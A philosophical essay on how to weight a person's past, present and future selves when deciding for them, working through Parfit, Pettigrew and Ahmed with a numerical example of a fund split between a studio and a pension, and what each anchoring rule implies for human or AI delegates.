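# Which stage of a person should set the weights? Five rules for counting past, present and future selves, and how each one fails

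## What are stage weights, and why must someone choose where to measure them from?

People's values change over a lifetime, and many decisions outlast the values that led to them. Philosophers and economists who study choice over time ask whose preferences should count in such a decision: those of the person who makes it, those of the older person who will live with it, or some blend. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to donate a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. If he opts in, he can never opt out. Fernando likes the idea, but he knows that by retirement his values will have shifted and he will want that money to go to his children. He isn't missing any information about the offer, but his present and future selves want different things, and only his present self can make the decision.

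A stage is a person as they are during one period of life, with the values and beliefs of that period, so Fernando at work and Fernando in retirement are two stages. The standard theory of rational choice defines the best option using a single set of beliefs and a single set of values. Someone therefore has to pick one stage's values or mix them. Mixing them means giving each stage a stage weight, which is the share its preferences receive when someone decides for the whole person. The person deciding may be Fernando himself, or the decision may fall to a delegate, meaning whoever acts for him over time, such as a guardian, a doctor or an AI assistant.

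Past stages raise the same question. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, then lost all interest in music and committed herself to particle physics. Friends now invite her to join a new band on the same day that a university offers her a place to study physics. Ignoring her earlier wish to play in a band means giving that earlier stage a weight of zero, which needs justifying as much as any other weight.

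### Connectedness and continuity

One possible reason is that a stage should count for more the more it has in common with the person who is deciding. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known defence of this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He distinguished two relations that are easily confused, and *Can you be selfish without a self?*, Moore and Gottlieb's lecture notes on his argument, briefly defines both. Psychological connectedness consists of direct mental links between two stages, such as remembering an experience, still holding a belief or desire, or keeping a character trait. There can be many such links or few, so connectedness comes in degrees. Psychological continuity needs only a chain of stages, each strongly connected to the next, so the first and last may have almost nothing in common.

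A woman of eighty may remember nothing of her life at ten and share none of that child's ambitions. She is then barely connected to the child but still continuous with her, because most of her memories and habits carried over from each year to the next.

Parfit imagined a range of operations in which a surgeon replaces more and more of a patient's body and mind, until at the far end the result is a different person. The patient survives the mildest operation but not the most drastic, yet nobody can say which operation in between ends his existence. In the middle cases, "will that person be me?" has no right answer, but whether to dread that person's pain still seems like a real question. Parfit concluded that identity can't justify our special concern for our own futures. If anything does, it is connectedness and continuity together, which he called Relation R. As Moore and Gottlieb explain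 in *Never forget where you came from*, identity is all or nothing, while Relation R holds to a degree and weakens over the years. On what they call the Moderate View, a person should therefore probably care somewhat less about their distant future self. Parfit had already written in 1976 that if what matters holds to a lesser degree, "it cannot be irrational to care less", a passage quoted in *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (Bartels and Urminsky, 2011).

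Moore and Gottlieb raise a reply to him: a self may be a biological fact that persists through every event in real lives, and they ask why a theory of rational choice should have to account for science-fiction surgery. Someone who accepts that reply has no obvious reason to let a stage's weight fade, since Fernando at forty and Fernando at eighty are the same organism. On the more radical Extreme View, nothing justifies special concern for one's own future, and a later stage has the same claim on us as any stranger.

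Suppose, though, that weights do follow connectedness. Connectedness is a relation between two stages, as distance is a relation between two towns, so it has to be measured from a particular stage. Fernando at forty is closely connected to himself at forty-five and only weakly connected to himself at eighty. At eighty, he is closely connected to himself at seventy-five and only weakly connected to himself at forty. A rule that weights stages by connectedness therefore gives no weights until someone chooses the stage to measure from, which is called the anchor.

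### Do people weigh their own futures this way?

Bartels and Urminsky, two marketing researchers, tested whether people behave as though they agreed with Parfit's claim about what is reasonable. They defined connectedness as the proportion of their defining psychological features that people expect to keep, and tried to raise or lower it.

In their first experiment, they approached 141 students one or two weeks before graduation. Some read that a person's core identity changes radically around graduation, and the rest read that it settles by the end of adolescence and hardly changes after that. All then made eight choices between a $120 gift certificate the following week and a certificate worth between $120 and $240 a year later, knowing that one student would win one of the options they had picked. On average, the students who expected to change wanted $67 extra to wait the year, compared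 with $51 for those who expected to stay the same.

The first passage may have made students unsure what they would like in a year, which is a good reason to take the money now and has nothing to do with selfishness towards a future self. Bartels and Urminsky tested this with 118 young adults. Some had to commit to one retailer immediately, while others could wait to choose until the certificate became usable. If doubt about future tastes explained the result, the passage should have affected the people who had to commit more, but it affected both groups about equally. With roughly thirty people in each of the four conditions, however, the study could easily have missed a modest gap. A third experiment, with 97 undergraduates, made no one-sided claim about change. Some judged how easily they could think of two reasons why their identity would stay stable over the next year, and the others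 judged how easily they could think of ten. The ten-reasons group found the task harder, rated themselves less connected to their future selves, and chose to buy a laptop whose price was falling 1.8 months sooner.

Later evidence is mixed. Hershfield, Brimhall and Kerbel (2025), in *Exploring the distribution and correlates of future self-continuity*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of over 6,000 Americans and again found a link between people's sense of continuity with their future selves and their savings and financial well-being. This is a correlation, and wealth might well make the future self easier to identify with. Lu and Loeckenhoff (2024), in *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting*, studied 461 adults at distances from six months to ten years. They found no significant association between how steeply a person's sense of connection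 fell off and how steeply that person discounted delayed rewards. Bartels and Urminsky (2015), in *To Know and to Care*, made the related claim that thinking about what else the money could buy restrains spending mainly in people who feel connected to their future selves. In a 2026 replication, Chandler and Kline Struhl found that such thoughts did restrain spending, but that connectedness made no difference to the effect.

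Felt connectedness, then, probably has some influence on patience, but probably not a large one. Even a large influence wouldn't settle the stage weights, because the experiments measured how much money people pass on to a later self, and someone can be generous with money towards a person whose values they would never defer to. Fernando might save more for the pensioner and still refuse him a say over the charities. In the third experiment, asking people for ten reasons instead of two changed how connected they felt, so a delegate who took the weights from a questionnaire could get different weights by rewording it.

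### The weighting formula

Write c(i,j) for the connectedness between stage i and stage j, on a scale from 0 for no links to 1 for the connectedness of a stage to itself. The weight of stage j from anchor i is stage j's share of all the connectedness that i has to any stage, including i itself:

w(i,j) = c(i,j) / Σₖ c(i,k)

The sum runs over every stage k in the person's life, so the weights from any one anchor add up to 1. The value of an option from anchor i is then the weighted sum of the stages' utilities, where u(j,X) is a number for how much stage j values option X:

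V(i,X) = Σⱼ w(i,j) · u(j,X)

Pettigrew defends a theory of this kind, based on a weighted average of the utilities of all a person's selves. The formula above is only one way to set the weights.

If connectedness to every other stage is zero, the anchor counts only itself, and the formula amounts to the familiar advice to do whatever you now prefer. If connectedness is 1 between all stages, every stage gets the same weight from every anchor, so it doesn't matter where anyone measures from. In most lives, connectedness falls between these extremes, and the weights depend on which stage is the anchor.

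c(i,j) also need not equal c(j,i). Bartels and Urminsky use a definition of connectedness as the proportion of the current self's features that persist. If we apply it in both directions, someone who has ten defining features when young, keeps five and acquires fifteen more is connected at 0.5 looking forward (5 of 10) but 0.25 looking back (5 of 20). The example below uses symmetric numbers, partly for simplicity and partly because the anchors disagree even then.

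### Mara's fund

Mara has three stages: A when she is young, B in middle age and C in later life. Neighbouring stages have a connectedness of 0.5, while A and C have only 0.2. She can earmark a fund for either a studio (option X) or a pension (option Y). The utility of the studio minus the utility of the pension is +6 for A, −2 for B and −6 for C. So A strongly prefers the studio, C prefers the pension just as strongly, and B mildly prefers the pension.

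From A, the connectedness figures are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, which sum to 1.7. The weighted difference is (1 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 6) / 1.7 = 3.8 / 1.7, or about +2.24. The same calculation from the other two anchors gives:

| Anchor | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Studio minus pension | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.12 | +2.24 | studio |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −1.00 | pension |
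| C | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.59 | −3.41 | pension |

All three rows use the same fund, preferences and connectedness figures. Only the anchor differs, and it determines the result. A's weighting does count her later stages, which bring her +6 down to +2.24. But with her connectedness to B held at 0.5, her connectedness to C would have to be more than 0.83 for her weighting to favour the pension.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that a unit of utility means the same thing at every stage. In standard decision theory, utilities represent one person's preferences at one time, and the size of the unit is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose A's feelings are twice as strong as her numbers represent, so that her difference is +12. The result from anchor B then changes from −1 to +0.5, and the middle-aged Mara should choose the studio. Anyone who uses the formula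 therefore needs some way to compare A's enthusiasm with C's, and comparing one's own feelings across thirty years may be nearly as hard as comparing them with a neighbour's.

Mara's case is also simpler than many real ones, because stages B and C will have the same values whatever she does with the money. Pettigrew's Aneri, by contrast, is choosing between police work and conservation work. If she trains for the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, so her choice helps determine which later stage will exist to be consulted. A delegate's actions can change a person's values in the same way.

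### Five rules and three tests

The literature has no settled name for a rule that fixes the anchor at each time, so "anchoring rule" will have to do. Mara or her delegate could adopt any of these five, of which the fourth does without an anchor:

1. The present stage sets the weights, so the anchor moves along as Mara does.
2. The originating stage, the one that gave an instruction or began a task, remains the anchor for as long as the task lasts.
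3. An idealized stage, a hypothetical Mara with fuller information and better reflection, serves as the anchor in place of any stage she actually lives through.
4. Under time-neutral aggregation, all stages count equally, whatever their place in time.
5. Under a fixed policy, Mara chooses a plan for all later situations once, from one standpoint, and she or her delegate then follows it.

Three tests can tell these rules apart. The first checks for a reversal, which is a change in the ranking of the same two options as time passes, with no new information about them. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives an everyday example. At 1pm someone wants to spend five minutes on social media and would rather not log on at all than spend thirty. By 1.05pm, once logged on, they want the thirty. By 1.31pm they are back to their first ranking and regret the half hour. Most of us side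 with the 1pm preference, and Pettigrew suggests that this may be because the change is brief and lasts only while the person is in one particular situation. Mara's change of mind is neither brief nor tied to one situation. B prefers the pension and won't go back to the earlier ranking, so it's much harder to dismiss B's view as a lapse.

The second test looks for a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable when offered but together leave the person worse off than not trading. Suppose Mara's fund starts out as a pension and the provider charges a small fee to change the earmark. If A pays to switch to the studio and B later pays to switch back, Mara ends up with the pension she started with, minus two fees. Philosophers disagree about how damning this is. Pettigrew denies that being open to exploitation makes a person irrational, and on that view a money pump is a drawback to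 weigh against others.

The third test is about when a rule calls for an override, meaning an act against what the present stage wants. A delegate who keeps Mara's money in the pension while A is asking for the studio overrides A. An override is paternalism when the delegate does it for the present stage's own good. Suppose the roof of a particular studio is about to fall in, and A won't listen. If the delegate refuses to buy it for that reason, that is paternalism in the plain sense, because the refusal protects A.

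### Imprudence as a wrong to someone else

Refusing A the studio for the sake of the pension is a different kind of act, and Parfit's view of imprudence helps to explain why. We normally treat imprudence as a failure of reason. Moore and Gottlieb give the example of staying up late and turning off all your alarms the night before a big exam. But if it isn't irrational to care less about a future self to whom you are weakly connected, even extreme recklessness towards your own old age seems beyond criticism. Parfit suggested criticising great imprudence as immoral rather than irrational, because it does to a later self something like what it would be wrong to do to another person.

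Moore and Gottlieb set out two explanations of why this would be wrong, and which one is right matters a lot for a delegate. On the consequentialist explanation, the imprudent person makes things worse for someone, in this case their future self. That gives anybody who can prevent the harm a reason to do so, including a delegate. On the agent-relative explanation, each person has a special responsibility to look after their own future selves, and imprudence neglects it. This responsibility belongs to Mara. Her guardian might share it because of the role, but it is far from clear that a financial adviser or a piece of software does.

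When the delegate keeps the money in the pension, A loses 6 units by her own reckoning and gets nothing back. The delegate can't claim to act for A's own good, since the gains go to B and C. If C is roughly like another person to A, then overriding A resembles stopping one person from harming another, which even firm opponents of paternalism usually accept. The override may still be wrong, but not because it is paternalistic.

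There are two reasons to be careful with this argument. C is not wholly another person. A's connectedness is 0.2 to C and 0.5 to B, so an override that protects B is much closer to ordinary paternalism than one that protects C. The bigger problem is that a loss to someone else is not always a wrong to them. A stranger who would benefit greatly from A's savings has no right to them, and A does not wrong the stranger by building a studio. To show that A wrongs C, the delegate would have to show that C is entitled to some of the fund, and a utility difference of −6 can't establish that. It could mean that C goes hungry, which looks like the great imprudence Parfit had in mind, or that C takes fewer holidays. In the second case, a delegate who overrides A avoids the charge of paternalism but can be accused of taking A's money to benefit someone with no claim on it.

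## What goes wrong if the present stage always sets the weights?

Letting Mara's present stage set the weights is the easiest way to ensure that the delegate never overrides A, and so can't be accused of taking her money for someone else. But the delegate then reverses its priorities, favouring the studio while Mara is young and the pension once she reaches middle age.

### Why the present stage has a claim

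Parfit did much to build a theory out of the familiar advice to do whatever you now prefer. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) describes the view he wanted to replace, the Self-interest Theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself and should count every part of his future equally. In *Reasons and Persons*, he developed the rival present-aim theory, on which each of us has most reason to do what would best achieve the aims we have now.

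Parfit's main argument was that the self-interest theory is an unstable middle position between impartial morality and the present-aim theory. It lets a person favour herself over strangers just because she is herself, but doesn't let her favour today over next year just because it is today. Impartial morality forbids both, and the present-aim theory permits both. A defender of the self-interest theory therefore needs a reason to treat them differently. The obvious reason is that a person is a single thing that lasts a lifetime, but this looks weaker if what matters is a connection that fades over time.

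Under the present-aim theory, A doesn't have to care about B or C. They count in her decision only as much as she cares about them now, and the weighting formula is one proposal about how much that is.

The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, reaches a similar view from the theory of belief. A time-slice is a person at a moment. Hedden argues that what someone ought to think at a moment doesn't depend directly on what they thought before, and that their own past and future opinions should influence them in the same way as other people's do. In one of his cases, a teletransporter scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. To work out what the woman in Los Angeles should believe, we only need to know what evidence she has, not whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Hedden has kept this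 view, which Dizikes (2026) presents in *Using reason, again and again*, a profile for MIT News.

Hedden's paper covers only belief, so its argument doesn't transfer easily to Mara's fund. He imagines Frank, a physicist who switches between four interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without learning anything new. Frank looks irrational, and Hedden can explain why without any rule about consistency over time. Frank has the same evidence all day, and people with the same evidence ought to have the same beliefs. That explanation doesn't work when A wants a studio and B wants a pension, because no body of evidence settles what both of them should want. If Mara's wishes changed as often as Frank's beliefs, a delegate who followed the present stage would have no grounds for ignoring any of them.

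Hedden's view also fits poorly with weights based on connectedness. If a person's other stages have the same standing as other people, A has no special reason to care about B. Hedden considers letting earlier beliefs constrain later ones in proportion to Parfit's Relation R, but he objects that defenders of this proposal would have to explain why that relation affects what anyone should believe. His view gives some support to letting the present stage decide, but none to fading weights.

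Podgorski (2016) objects that there could be norms for what people do over time, such as reasoning, even if what a person ought to think at each moment depended on that moment alone. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), Hedden replies that there may be requirements on reasoning, so long as they derive from requirements on single moments. The dispute matters in practice for a delegate, because Mara may take weeks to decide about a pension, and if asked halfway through, she may give an opinion she is about to abandon.

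A simpler argument is probably stronger than any of this. Only the present Mara is there to answer questions, and to feel humiliated when someone ignores her answers. C is a forecast, which a careless or dishonest delegate could use to justify almost anything. Pettigrew adds that people who must act on the values of stages they don't recognise become alienated from their own choices, and the theory's demands seem foreign to them. He makes this objection to equal weights, but it also counts against any rule that puts the anchor at a stage other than the present one.

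### Mara pays twice for the pension she already had

In this version, Mara starts with the pension, and each change to the earmark reduces every stage's value by 0.5. Since the weights from any anchor add up to 1, this loss also lowers the weighted value by 0.5, whichever stage is deciding. The table compares the three possible outcomes with keeping the pension throughout.

| Course of events | From A | From B | From C |
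|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pension | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to the studio and stay there | +1.74 | −1.50 | −3.91 |
| Switch to the studio, then back | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

A sees a gain of 1.74 and pays for the studio. The fund stays the same, but Mara grows older, and B would rather be down 1.00 with a pension than down 1.50 with a studio, so B pays to switch back. Mara now has the pension she started with, minus 1, and all three stages agree that she should have left it alone.

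A made what economists and philosophers call a naive choice. She picked the plan that looked best at the time and assumed that later stages would carry it out. A sophisticated chooser first predicts what later stages will do, then picks the best outcome they will leave in place. If A were sophisticated, she would work backwards from B's choice. She would know that B will switch back, so she can't have the studio for life and must choose between 0 and −1.00. She would therefore decline the first trade, which would stop the pump.

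Her foresight still leaves her with a pension she doesn't want. If she were offered a studio contract that B couldn't undo, she would pay up to 2.24 for it, with 0.5 going to the fee and as much as 1.74 to the lock. Someone who could stick to the plan without a lock would save that second amount. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) makes the same point about a person who means to stream one episode in a coffee break and then wants a second.

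Oddly, foresight can also make A prefer a higher fee. Suppose the provider raises the price of a switch from 0.5 to 1.01. B no longer finds it worth switching back, so A can buy the studio knowing that she will keep it, and she comes out 1.23 ahead.

The same arithmetic limits the damage from the pump. B pays only while the fee is below 1.00, so one change of mind costs each stage less than 2. A trader can gain more only if Mara changes her mind again or if there are more people like her to trade with.

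### Ahmed's argument against fading concern

Mara loses money because A and B want different things. The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that connectedness leads to trouble even when every stage wants exactly the same thing, and that caring less about one's future on Parfit's grounds is therefore irrational. Pettigrew reconstructs the argument for a person who values a single good, chocolate that she must eat on the day it arrives. Write D(t,u) for the number of blocks at time t that she would, at t, accept in place of one block at a later time u. If one block today is as good to her as two tomorrow, D is 0.5. The argument uses three conditions on D:

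| Condition | What has to stay the same | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | Her discount for a wait that starts today, whatever today's date is | D(t, t+a) = D(s, s+a) |
| Delay Consistency | Her discount today for an extra wait, whether that wait starts soon or far in the future | D(t, u+a) / D(t, u) = D(t, v+a) / D(t, v) |
| Time Consistency | Her discount for one particular wait, as the date of that wait gets nearer | D(t, u+a) / D(t, u) = D(s, u+a) / D(s, u) |

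On Monday, for example, she might regard one block on Thursday as equal to two on Friday. Time Consistency requires her to think the same on Tuesday. Pettigrew proves that anyone who satisfies Stationarity satisfies either both of the other two conditions or neither. Someone who satisfies all three must discount exponentially, multiplying by the same factor for each extra day.

Ahmed's argument then has four premises:

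1. Rationality requires Stationarity.
2. Anyone who discounts by connectedness violates Delay Consistency.
3. Anyone who satisfies Stationarity but violates Delay Consistency is open to exploitation.
4. Anyone who is open to exploitation is irrational.

Someone who discounts by connectedness is irrational by the first premise if they violate Stationarity, and by the other three if they satisfy it.

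The claim about Delay Consistency depends on the fact that mental links fade at different speeds. Pettigrew expects to forget within minutes that he scratched his nose, but to remember for years a friend's message about her due date. The short-lived links go first, so connectedness drops steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose half of a woman's links disappear at 90% a year and the other half at 10% a year. Her connectedness to her future self is 0.50 after one year and 0.41 after two. The first year of waiting for a block of chocolate therefore halves its value to her, while the second reduces what remains by only 18%.

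A trader can use the difference to profit at her expense. Suppose she is due 100 blocks in a year and another 100 the year after. Today she would give up 40 of the earlier blocks for 50 extra later ones, because 50 × 0.41 is slightly more than 40 × 0.50. A year later, the second batch is only one year away, so she values it at half as much as blocks she can have immediately. She therefore gives up 60 of those later blocks for 35 right away. She agreed to both trades, but she ends up with 95 and 90 blocks instead of 100 and 100, which is fewer on both dates.

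Mara's own connectedness figures break the same condition in the other direction. A's connectedness to later stages is multiplied by 0.5 in the step from A to B, and by 0.4 in the step from B to C, where it drops from 0.5 to 0.2. If her A-to-C figure were 0.25 instead of 0.2, she would meet the condition and discount exponentially. But A and B would still disagree about her fund, with A favouring the studio by 2 and B favouring the pension by 1. Ahmed's conditions concern a good that every stage wants equally, so satisfying them protects people whose concern for the future fades, but not people whose values change.

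### Is a person irrational because someone could exploit her?

Pettigrew's first reply is that rationality doesn't require Stationarity. Ahmed finds it strange that someone's concern for tomorrow should depend on today's date, but Pettigrew answers that dates can matter for ordinary reasons. Suppose that 1 March is a forgettable day for Alice, while on 1 September her first child is born. She will carry far more of her experiences into the next day in September than she did in March, so she is more closely connected to that day and has reason to discount it less.

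This is convincing, but it only narrows the argument, as Pettigrew accepts. Some people's days are all much alike, and they satisfy Stationarity. But their links still fade at different speeds, so a trader can exploit them. If exploitability implies irrationality, at least some people who discount as Parfit suggests are irrational.

Pettigrew therefore turns to that last step, and first shows that it would make every change of preference irrational. Suppose a friend has spare tickets to two musicals tonight, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton* and pay a little for that ticket. By the afternoon you prefer *In the Heights* and pay a little to swap. You end up with a ticket you could have had for free. Anyone who ever switches between two options can be exploited in this way, whatever their reason for switching. So if being exploitable were enough to make someone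 irrational, Fernando would be irrational for coming to care more about his children's inheritance.

His second reply is that a preference isn't irrational just because some possible sequence of offers could exploit it. He compares this with a well-known argument about belief. Someone who is 90% sure that Andi is under five feet tall, but only 40% sure that Andi is under six feet, will pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet, and will sell for £4 a bet that costs her £10 if Andi is under six. She loses at least £5 whatever Andi's height. But she may never be offered both bets, so the possible loss isn't the whole case against her beliefs. The better case is that some other set of beliefs would do better on average over all the bets she might face. Mathematicians can prove this because the money is worth the same to her throughout.

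There is no such proof for the theatre tickets. If you had preferred *In the Heights* all day, you would have saved two payments. But if your friend had offered you a choice in the morning with no chance to swap later, with that preference you would have picked *In the Heights*, which you actually wanted less that morning. Whether that counts as doing better depends on whether we ask you in the morning or in the afternoon, and there's no neutral standpoint from which to average the two answers. Pettigrew also endorses a separate argument against the same step, made by Sarah Moss, another philosopher who favours a time-slice view.

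He seems to be right that Mara is not irrational, but his point about standpoints has a limit. A and B disagree about the studio but not about the round trip. The pension minus 1 is worse than the pension from every anchor in the table, so at least one thing went wrong regardless of who is right about the studio.

### A delegate that meets the same trader again

Pettigrew argues, in part, that people have little reason to expect the particular pair of offers that would exploit them. That's fair for one person on one afternoon, but much less reassuring for an AI assistant that handles a thousand accounts and always follows the present stage. A trader who deals with the assistant regularly can learn the pattern and choose to make that pair of offers because it pays best. At a fee of 0.5, the trader takes 1 unit from every stage of every client who changes her mind.

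The other part of his case holds however many adversaries there are. Their profits don't show that A should have wanted a pension or that B should have wanted a studio. But the delegate can see that the round trip was a waste without knowing which of them was right. Repeated losses of this kind would be good evidence that the delegate trades badly, though Mara could still be perfectly rational throughout.

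Sophisticated choice is the natural repair, but it works only if the delegate can foresee the change. A trader who has watched thousands of people reach middle age may predict B better than A's delegate can. A ban on completing round trips would also stop the loss, but B wants to switch back, so enforcing the ban would mean overriding B, and the rule's whole appeal was that it avoids overrides.

A delegate that anticipates changes of mind also has to guard against threats, as well as trades. Suppose Mara already has the studio. A knows that if a trader offers B a switch for 0.5, B will accept, and from A's anchor that outcome is 2.74 worse than keeping the studio. So A would pay the trader up to 2.74 never to make the offer. A naive A, who assumes that B will keep the studio, would pay nothing.

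### Has she changed her mind, or only her answer?

So far, Mara's wishes have been known exactly and have changed only once. Real people's wishes are harder to know and change more often. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how steady people's moral judgments are over a couple of weeks. They recruited 1,410 people through an online survey and asked them which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life the transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes.

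Participants made 60 of these comparisons per session, in up to five sessions with up to three days between them. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order so that people wouldn't remember them. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. People who considered more features changed their answers more often, as did people who took longer to answer, though the effect of time was modest. This suggests that carelessness isn't the full explanation.

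Some of the movement looks like real change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12). Among the 147 people with the steadiest answers and models, the models became simpler over time, with more of the decision resting on the most important features. These people may have been working out what they really thought, or they may have been getting tired. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that a record of choices can't show which, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

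Another 153 people were unsteady in both their answers and their models. The importance of each feature changed a great deal for this group, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the size of the shift. This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the measure adds up all the changes so far and can only rise.

Computer models also had more trouble predicting this group. With neural networks trained on each person's own choices, the error rate was 0.16 higher than for the steadiest group. With a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's choices together, it was 0.05 higher. Pure noise would produce a gap like this, because random choices can't be predicted. But in three of the four tests, the predictions also got worse as time passed after training. A constant level of noise wouldn't cause that, although growing boredom might.

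A delegate that acts on the latest answer would therefore often mistake noise for change. For a rough estimate, suppose it asks Mara about the fund once a month, and people like her really change their minds about once in ten years. If she gives an answer she doesn't mean 6% of the time, her first surprising answer has only about a 12% chance of reflecting a real change. If she does so 20% of the time, the chance is about 3%.

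Suppose the delegate moves the fund whenever Mara's answer changes. Even at the lower rate, and even if her values never change, it will make about 13 needless switches in ten years. Even without an adversary, every stage would lose about 6.7 units to these switches, more than the 6 that A stands to gain from the studio. The calculation assumes that the slips are independent. Mara may also be steadier about her own pension than about strangers' kidneys, so the true figures are probably lower.

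A defender of the rule can reply that the present stage's values set the weights, and that an answer is only evidence of those values. Earlier answers are evidence too, so the delegate can wait for confirmation without giving authority to an earlier stage. On the same assumptions, if slips happen 6% of the time, three surprising answers in a row would raise the chance of a real change to about 97%. If slips happen 20% of the time, it would take six such answers.

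This reply seems correct, and it makes the rule much more sensible. But when B really does arrive, the delegate will treat her as a mistake for several months. Asking twice in one sitting would shorten the wait, because someone who contradicts herself within the hour has almost certainly not changed her values. The kidney experiment included such repeats, but its main measure of stability pools them with repeats from days apart.

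### What later stages pay

Even a delegate that knew exactly what Mara wants today would leave C exposed to large losses. Under A's weights, A buys the studio whenever 6 − (0.5 × 2) − (0.2 × C's loss) is above zero. C loses 6 in the example, but A would still buy the studio for a gain to herself of 6 if C lost 24. A delegate that followed the rule would arrange the purchase even if a loss that size meant hunger in old age.

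An early stage can spend what a later one needs, so giving every stage a turn at being the present does not make the rule fair. When C's turn comes, the delegate will measure everything from her, but there may be no fund left to decide about. C does better in the money pump, where two fees are lost but B can switch back and C gets her pension. If the studio is an irreversible purchase, like Fernando's binding offer, B cannot switch back, so a trader has nothing to sell her and C bears the loss of 6.

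Nobody overrides anyone in that story. A wanted the studio and got it, and when C would like a pension instead, no delegate refuses her, because the money was spent decades earlier. A count of overrides includes only refusals to a stage that exists at the time, so the present-stage rule gets a perfect score even though C has no pension.

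## What goes wrong if the stage that began a task keeps authority over it?

A delegate that always follows the present stage changes course whenever Mara does. One way to keep it steady is to keep the stage that gave an instruction as the anchor until the task ends. If A asks for the studio, the delegate uses A as the anchor for every later decision about the fund, even after Mara has become B or C.

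Letting the stage that began a task keep authority over it is close to how we ordinarily treat instructions, which we take to mean what the person giving them meant. Suppose A, Mara's earlier self, paints and asks for a studio with good light. B, her middle-aged self, has stopped painting and takes "good light" to mean a decent desk lamp. A delegate that reads the phrase B's way could buy a windowless room. Long projects also need a stable aim. If a studio takes ten years to save for, plan and build, changing the aim after five may waste everything done up to then.

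The rule also removes a reason to stall. An adviser who earns commission on pensions and follows the present stage's instructions could find excuses to delay A's purchase until B takes over and asks for a pension. If A keeps authority over the task, the adviser gains nothing by waiting, though he may still gain by influencing which stage gives the first instruction.

With only one task, there is no reversal. Measured from A, the studio is better by 2.24, and a delegate that keeps measuring from A will still get that answer in thirty years. The money pump from the previous section also fails, because the delegate won't pay to switch the fund back to the pension.

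### Two tasks and one fund

B can also give instructions, and one may concern the same fund. A task is open if it tells the delegate to keep something a certain way until further notice. A's open task is to keep the fund for the studio, and B's is to keep it for the pension. Each change still costs 0.5.

Suppose the delegate reviews A's task on the 1st of every month and B's on the 15th. On the 1st, the fund is in the pension. Judged from A's anchor, moving it to the studio gains 2.24 and costs 0.5, so the delegate moves it. On the 15th, judged from B's anchor, moving it back gains 1.00 and costs another 0.5, so the delegate moves it back. The table compares each position with leaving the fund in the pension from the start.

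| Latest move | Fees so far | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the studio, for A | 0.5 | +1.74 | −1.50 | −3.91 |
| Back to the pension, for B | 1.0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| To the studio, for A | 1.5 | +0.74 | −2.50 | −4.91 |
| Back to the pension, for B | 2.0 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| To the studio, for A | 2.5 | −0.26 | −3.50 | −5.91 |

By the third move to the studio, leaving the fund alone would have been better even for A. The delegate continues because it can't recover the fees already paid, and the next move, judged from its own anchor, gains as much as the first move did from its anchor.

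Every stage loses 1 in each round, or 12 a year, which is twice what A could gain from the studio. Under the present-stage rule, Mara lost two fees for one change of mind, and then the losses stopped because A no longer had a say. Under this rule, one change of mind can keep the cycle going until the fund runs out. The provider can collect the fees without being cunning or knowing anything about Mara.

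A single delegate handling both tasks would probably notice by the second month. The danger is greater if a solicitor handles A's task and an adviser handles B's, or if two programs handle them and neither has access to the other's instructions.

Foresight can break the cycle, but Mara's values then have little to do with the outcome. Suppose the fund pays out on a known date, and B's task is the last one up for review. Whoever handles it will use that review to move the fund into the pension. Anyone handling A's task can predict this and shouldn't pay for a studio that won't last. If A's task comes last, the fund goes to the studio for the same reason. With no known last date, each handler should give way only to an opponent who is certain to keep switching back, so a crude program that never looks ahead would beat a careful human adviser.

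The rule settles which stage has authority over each task, but not which task takes priority when two conflict, so someone has to rank them. If the oldest task takes priority, A controls the fund for life. If the newest does, B takes over as soon as she speaks, which in effect lets her cancel what A began.

### Can a later stage cancel the task?

If B can close A's task and open her own, she will do so once she wants the pension, and from then on the delegate measures from B. It makes the same decisions as if it had followed the present stage all along, including the ones that waste two fees. The only difference is that A's instruction stands until someone formally withdraws it. That helps somewhat, because the delegate wouldn't move the fund in response to a stray answer like those people gave in the kidney survey. But a delegate that follows the present stage can get the same protection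 by asking for confirmation.

If B can't close the task, A has good reason to open as many as she can. Giving an instruction takes her no effort, so she might as well give one for each thing Mara will ever own. Pettigrew raises a similar worry about resolute choice, the view that a person should pick the plan she likes best now and follow it whatever she later wants. A plan for her whole life would then bind her permanently, and he doubts that "the dead hand of the past" should have that much control. Ranking tasks by age makes the problem worse. If the oldest task always takes priority, even A may have no say over Mara's money, because at ten Mara may have told someone to spend it all on horses. An expiry date would help, but the stage that sets it has good reason to choose a late one.

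A more natural compromise is to let a later stage cancel only if she is of sound mind. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) tests this idea on a Jehovah's Witness whose faith forbids blood transfusions. The man signs a document refusing them even if he later asks for one, but when he is dying, he pleads for a transfusion. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident had temporarily deranged the man and he pleaded just as hard, Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy.

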